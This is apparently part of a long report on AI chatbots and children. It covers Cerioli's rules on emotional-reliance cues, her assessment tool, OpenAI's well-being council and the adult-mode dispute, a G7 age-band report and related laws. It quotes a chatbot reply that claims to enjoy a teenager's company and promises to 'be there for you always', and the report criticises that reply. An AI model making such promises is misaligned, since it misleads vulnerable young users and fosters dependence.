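Empathy was among the hardest points. Warmth may persuade a frightened teenager to ask for help, or it may make them more dependent on the chatbot. Both could well happen to the same teenagers, since those drawn to the friendlier chatbot in the experiment by Kim and colleagues tended to be more anxious. The participants were also unsure about phrases such as "I want to help", which are ordinary politeness from a person but imply that a machine wants something. They didn't settle whether a fictional character may claim physical sensations, as characters in stories often do.

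The participants also left open which products the rules should cover. Rules that applied only to tools made for teenagers would miss general chatbots, which teenagers also confide in. Covering general chatbots would mean either using age assurance to identify teenagers or making the chatbots more reserved with everyone, including adults who want them to be warm. The participants agreed on neither, and they didn't decide whether companion apps should meet the same standard. Protections should also vary with a child's stage of development, but the participants postponed choosing a term for this because "age-appropriate" has legal and political implications.

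Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* concludes that nobody under 18 should use companion apps. This rule is easier to state and enforce than Cerioli's, because nobody has to rate individual sentences, but it doesn't protect a fifteen-year-old who confides in a homework chatbot. Cerioli's rules would cover that case if they applied to general chatbots. For companion apps, the two approaches are similar in effect, because an app that gave up romance, exclusivity and tricks to prolong conversations would lose much of what it sells.

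The companies never got an adequate answer to their question about time and turn limits. Cerioli concedes that her approach can't fully settle it, and suggests that limits are less necessary when a chatbot has less emotional pull. This may be true, but nobody at the Lab tested it, and a teenager could still lose sleep using a chatbot that has never claimed to be a friend.

### Rating real chatbots

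By June 2026 the team had turned the cue families into an assessment tool. Cerioli told the OpenAI audience that it covers 15 behaviors, up from 12 in the Lab exercise, and that the team had consulted more than 20 experts for it. The team systematically asked experts at what point each behavior goes from appropriate to high risk, and used their answers to set a threshold for each. She reported strong consensus but gave no figure. A figure would be useful because experts who agree that a behavior is risky can still disagree about how much of it is acceptable.

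She then read out an example in which a teenager tells a chatbot that it is like a best friend. The chatbot answers that it is an AI system and can't experience friendship quite as humans do, but adds that it truly enjoys their conversations and that "you can count on me to be there for you always". Cerioli couldn't remember which model had produced this, and said they all do much the same.

She considers the disclaimer the right first step, but thinks it achieves little when the rest of the reply contradicts it. The chatbot's claim of enjoyment is an anthropomorphic cue, and its promise is a relational one. No company can keep that promise, since it may change or retire the model at any time. The reply would still satisfy a rule that only required a reminder. On the same panel, OpenAI's Chris Lehane listed regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI among five basic protections for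 minors. Cerioli doesn't oppose reminders, but her example suggests that they are weak protection by themselves. The example is only an illustration, and researchers would have to show teenagers the same warm reply with and without the disclaimer to find out how weak that protection is.

The March report refers readers to a separate publication, the "Emotional Reliance framework", for the full definitions and the rating method. It is unclear whether iRAISE has released it. Neither the framework nor scores for any named model had been found by early December 2026. In June, the Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026) announced the coalition's next major report, a separate project in which Cerioli and Daniel Hipp survey how generative AI may affect children up to 17.

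Cerioli also told the panel that a second Lab, on independent and critical thinking, would be held in autumn 2026. It would be directly relevant to the companies' question about when to give an answer and when to offer scaffolding. There is no known public account of this Lab either, though it may well have taken place.

The uncertainty is awkward because the coalition argues for outside checks. When iRAISE released the March report in New Delhi, the Paris Peace Forum's policy director, Adrien Abécassis, called for metrics that others can audit, according to the forum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The forum's *Recap of our Side Events at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) says that "principles are not enough." But outside researchers can't check a model against thresholds they haven't seen. The MIT Media Lab has a more open benchmark, described in its *Introducing the Open Benchmark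 of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It tests models over several turns for both harmful and supportive behavior. Cerioli's tool has the advantage of starting from what is particular to adolescents.

Even a published score would show only that a model stays within limits the experts chose. Cerioli acknowledges that it wouldn't show whether teenagers do better as a result. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for the state's lawmakers, finds little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It also notes that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing.

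Most proposals in this field are also untested. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) matched 36 risks to measures that might reduce them. Half of the links between a risk and a measure rested on proposals alone, and researchers had evaluated only 18% of the links. Five of the risks had no countermeasure.

The experts' judgment may also not hold in every country. Cerioli writes that common Western assumptions about adolescence and autonomy don't automatically apply elsewhere. She also writes that the coalition needs more input from clinicians and that young people don't yet have a fixed role in its methods and decisions.

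A stronger test would change one cue at a time in a chatbot that teenagers already use, and follow those teenagers for months. Outside researchers can't easily do this, because the companies control the models and the records of how people use them. Cerioli wants the coalition to press for access to that data and for long-term studies with the companies.

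## Advising OpenAI and governments, October 2025 to December 2026

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which gave Cerioli a formal channel to one of the companies that control the models. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight original members: Cerioli, David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College, Sara Johansen of Stanford, David Mohr of Northwestern University, Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, and Robert Ross, a former pediatrician who had led a large health foundation. Most of them study how technology affects mental health.

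OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising OpenAI, asking it questions and helping define healthy interaction with AI at all ages. Members meet the company's teams regularly to discuss, for example, how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. An earlier OpenAI post, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, gives the council a purely advisory role on product, research and policy. OpenAI wrote in the October announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The council has no veto, and OpenAI did not commit to publishing the council's advice or explaining why it rejects any.

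ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) recounts Ars Technica's early criticism that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention. A court case had already linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide. OpenAI also consults a separate network of clinicians whose work includes crisis intervention, which partly addresses the criticism. But the council was meant to define what a healthy conversation looks like, and doing that for a suicidal teenager requires a specialist.

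OpenAI credits the experts with some modest changes. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It says their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described working with council experts on a feature that lets adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. The company is the only source for both examples and doesn't identify who recommended what, so it is impossible to tell what Cerioli herself contributed.

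### The dispute over adult mode

The best-documented test of the council's influence is OpenAI's plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica, which its advisers opposed. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, proposed the feature in October 2025, the same month OpenAI announced the council. He said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, and OpenAI planned to release the feature at the start of 2026.

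OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January. The members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which would mean that Cerioli opposed the plan too. They argued that AI-generated erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around any age barrier. One member, whom the coverage doesn't name, used the phrase "sexy suicide coach".

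OpenAI planned to allow explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video. That limit does little to address the first objection, because emotional dependence on a chatbot develops through conversation.

OpenAI's age checks reportedly mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, which supported the second objection. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* gives this figure as a general error rate. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in June that the company gives users the teenage version whenever it is unsure of their age. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't protect a fifteen-year-old whom the system confidently classifies as an adult.

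OpenAI postponed the launch several times. In early September 2026 it still had no release date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had not abandoned the idea.

The council got the outcome it wanted, at least for now, but how much it contributed is unclear. A 12% error rate gave OpenAI good reason to wait, whatever its advisers thought. OpenAI also kept working on the feature after the January meeting, which suggests that the objections slowed the plan at most. Altman had announced the idea about three months before the reported briefing, so if that was the council's first look at it, OpenAI consulted the experts only after making a public promise. Cerioli, by contrast, advises companies to bring researchers in early.

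### A report for the G7

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and made protecting minors online one of its priorities. It asked scientists for contributions on generative AI and children, and Cerioli responded with Daniel Hipp of Children and Screens, a research institute that studies digital media and childhood. Their report, *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development*, came out at a webinar on 21 May 2026. Its sponsors presented it again in Paris on 15 June, around the time of the G7 summit in Evian.

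The report covers children from birth to 17, returning to the broad scope of Cerioli's 2024 forecast after two years in which she concentrated on teenagers. It divides childhood into four periods. For each, it describes the abilities children are building and examines whether particular uses of AI support those abilities or take their place. Active for Life's *What parents should know about generative AI and child development* summarizes the report as finding that AI can plausibly help when it provides scaffolding for learning, creativity and communication and leaves the effort to the child, and that harm becomes likely when it does the child's thinking or becomes the child's main companion or authority.

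Adam Dubé, a learning technology researcher at McGill University and one of the report's scientific editors, explained the policy for each age in an article for The Conversation. Spill reposted the article as *A safe AI strategy for Canadian youth should include age-associated risks*. The table combines his account with Active for Life's.

| Age | Possible benefit | Main risk | What policy would change |
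|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Baby monitors, sleep trackers and parenting assistants help adults respond to the child | The device distracts the adult or does the responding | Treat products that come between adult and infant more cautiously than tools that support the adult |
| 3 to 6 | Support for language and play, with an adult guiding | The child believes a fluent, personal voice has a mind, and plays less with people | Keep AI inside activities an adult leads, and don't let it be a stand-alone playmate or source of explanations |
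| 6 to 12 | Help with learning, creative work and communication | Less mental effort, weaker self-control, less time with other children | Require features that build the skills behind schoolwork and friendship |
| 12 to 18 | Support for autonomy, identity and judgment | Weaker independent judgment, more reliance, false expectations of relationships | Require default settings that don't increase reliance |

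The age bands make the most difference for the youngest children. A talking toy that is acceptable for a nine-year-old could be wrong for a four-year-old, and a single rule for everyone under 18 can't account for that. In its March 2026 guidance on screen use for under-fives, the British government tells parents not to let these children use AI tools, toys or chatbots at all, according to the UN's regional information centre. Under the G7 report, a four-year-old could still have some use with an adult. Sonia Livingstone endorsed the report and also sat on the scientific panel that reviewed the British guidance, so the difference may be more about how to advise parents than about the science.

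The table contains little that a regulator could enforce for teenagers. "Don't increase reliance" is an aim, and a company would need something like the cue thresholds in Cerioli's assessment tool to know whether it had met it.

At OpenAI's June 2026 panel, Cerioli gave the age bands as under 3, under 6, under 13 and under 18, but summaries of the report put the last boundary at 12. The difference matters because 13 is the usual minimum age for an account, and a twelve-year-old would fall under different rules depending on which version a government copied. A service applying the bands would also have to tell twelve-year-olds from thirteen-year-olds, when OpenAI's checks were reportedly having trouble telling minors from adults. This matters less for the first two bands, since the intended age for a baby monitor or a plush toy is clear without checking the user.

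Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about age. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia published a review in *Pediatrics* in March 2026 that also considers how the benefits and risks vary between age groups. *New Research*, from Bickham's Digital Wellness Lab, describes an analysis of more than 30 policy documents on AI and children, most of which treated everyone from birth to 17 as one group. Bickham advised on Cerioli's March report, so the hospital's review is the more independent support.

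Cerioli told the OpenAI audience that 50 experts had endorsed the report, including Livingstone and Irakli Beridze, who heads a UN centre on AI and robotics. Both had worked with her coalition before. Livingstone spoke at its first Lab, and Beridze sat on a panel that Cerioli moderated in 2025. According to TLC Lab, Dubé's research group, his fellow editor Nandini Asavari Bharadwaj works part-time for everyone.AI. These ties are not improper in a small field, but they mean that the endorsements show agreement among people already close to the project, which is weaker than review by outsiders. The subtitle also refers to a consensus on "anticipated" benefits and risks, and the experts' agreement on a forecast does not show that it has come true.

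When it publicized the report, the Paris Peace Forum highlighted that nearly three in four American teenagers use generative AI for advice, emotional support or sensitive questions. It also cited a finding that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use it for mental health advice. The first category is broad enough to include a question about acne, so the second figure is a better guide to how many young people take serious troubles to a chatbot.

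### What the G7 adopted

The G7's digital ministers agreed on principles before the summit, and a G7 statement quoted by Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, committed members to "providing a safe digital space" for children's development, education and well-being. This general commitment contains no age bands or limits on how a chatbot may talk to a child, and there is no sign that the G7 adopted either.

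Such a commitment leaves much to each country, as Canada's case shows. An article in Policy Options criticized the national AI strategy for promising "AI learning kits" to only 3,000 of about 420,000 public educators. In the same month as the summit, Dubé found that Canada's proposed rules still treated young people as one group.

### Three different requests

On the June panel, Cerioli, Lehane and Clara Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, agreed on many points, so their proposals are easy to misattribute.

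Cerioli mainly asked that people judge an AI product by its behavior as well as its content. She said she would watch *Jurassic Park* with her 13-year-old but not with her three-year-old, and that parents already understand such age ratings. A film rating covers what appears on the screen, but a chatbot rating also has to cover how the chatbot interacts, because language feels social to a child even when every sentence is harmless.

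She also wanted companies and researchers to involve young people much earlier, since teenagers raise questions that adults don't think to ask. Her coalition has made some effort to do this, launching a manifesto by 95 young people from around the world at the same Paris event as the G7 report.

Chappaz made the clearest call that day for giving scientists the company data they need to study how people use AI. EU law has tried to give them similar access to data from large online platforms. Cerioli's March report makes a case similar to Chappaz's.

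Chappaz also wants every AI tool that children use to have a child mode on by default, which she argued is impossible without age verification. She said children in France open their first social media account at age eight on average, although the platforms' minimum age is 13. She wants companies to evaluate models before children can use them, and said some regulation is necessary.

Lehane proposed a global children's AI safety institute. He said the AI safety institutes that governments have set up over the past few years have focused on catastrophic risk, and he wanted an existing or new one to set global standards for children. A further OpenAI proposal, *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, would require companies to assess the risks to young people every year, taking account of their stage of development and evidence from actual use. In substance, this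 is close to what Cerioli wants. But providers would assess themselves, a problem that outside access to data is meant to correct.

Asked what she would like to see within a year, Cerioli said she hoped that products would keep improving and that parents could begin to trust them. She didn't ask for a law, but she isn't against regulation. The G7 report calls for policies suited to each stage of childhood, and her 2024 report called for stricter legal rules. In public, though, she has been far more specific about how chatbots should behave than about who should punish companies whose chatbots don't behave that way.

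### Bans and current law

Common Sense Media would keep everyone under 18 off companion apps, while Cerioli would let teenagers use AI but restrict how it behaves. Many researchers share her reluctance about bans. Mariya Stoilova of the London School of Economics, quoted in LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood*, says that children themselves are asking for guidance, skills and safeguards rather than bans. Their request is a good reason to listen to them about design, but it isn't evidence that the apps are safe. Research Money's *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots?* reports a stronger objection from researchers and civil liberties advocates, who think blunt bans may harm the children they are supposed to protect. That is at least possible for a teenager with nobody else to talk to.

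Legislators can regulate social media and chatbots differently. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would bar children under 16 from having social media accounts. For chatbots, according to Dubé, it would instead regulate conduct, including manipulative techniques for keeping users engaged.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, however they are labelled. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue.

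The law and Cerioli's seven rules both cover disclosure, self-harm and sex. The law has no general ban on flattering a teenager, claiming to enjoy their company or promising always to be there. The best-friend reply she read out in June would probably meet its disclosure requirement. Her rules cover more of what a chatbot says, but nobody can sue over a breach of them.

OpenAI has since adopted restrictions much closer to Cerioli's. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. It also guides students toward a solution instead of giving it to them, and a parent or teenager can set hours when this study mode comes on by default. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took the launch as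 an admission that the company can remove harmful features and chooses to leave them in for adults. Even readers who doubt that adults need the same limits can accept the narrower point, which Cerioli also makes, that these behaviors are adjustable.

Common Sense Media then tested ChatGPT for Teens and in October rated it an unacceptable risk, finding that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the promised guardrails weren't working as described. This is a problem for any approach that relies on design, because a company can accept nearly every rule on Cerioli's list and still ship a product that breaks them, and parents will not know until somebody outside the company checks.

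### Advising the companies she assesses

Cerioli advises OpenAI, works with it and its competitors in iRAISE, and develops the tool meant to rate their models. Someone in this position might soften a criticism to keep her access, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement of the council whether members are paid, and everyone.AI doesn't name its funders in its public descriptions of its work, so an outsider can't tell how much money is involved, if any.

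By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six council members, and Johansen and Przybylski were not among them. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen, apparently the same person, as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. Hiring an adviser may be the most effective way to act on her advice, but it also gives the remaining members a reason, however slight, to think of the company as a future employer.

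The argument for working with the companies is that only they can change their models. Advocates can publish reports for years without changing how ChatGPT responds to teenagers, whereas a council member can raise a problem with the team responsible. Cerioli's research has also benefited, since it began with questions from company staff. If accounts of the adult mode dispute are right, council members were also willing to oppose a plan the chief executive had publicly backed.

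But the public knows about that opposition only because the Wall Street Journal reported it. When the council advises in private, outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI follows its advice, and the company can cite the council in announcements whether or not it does. If OpenAI published the council's recommendations with its own responses, outsiders could judge whether the arrangement works, and members would be less likely to appear to endorse decisions they had opposed.

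Cerioli criticizes the industry in public. She read out the best-friend reply at OpenAI's own event, though she couldn't name the model behind it. Common Sense Media belongs to the same coalition as OpenAI, but it gave its harshest verdict to a named OpenAI product. Membership evidently doesn't prevent such criticism, and Cerioli's team could do the same by publishing its ratings for each model.
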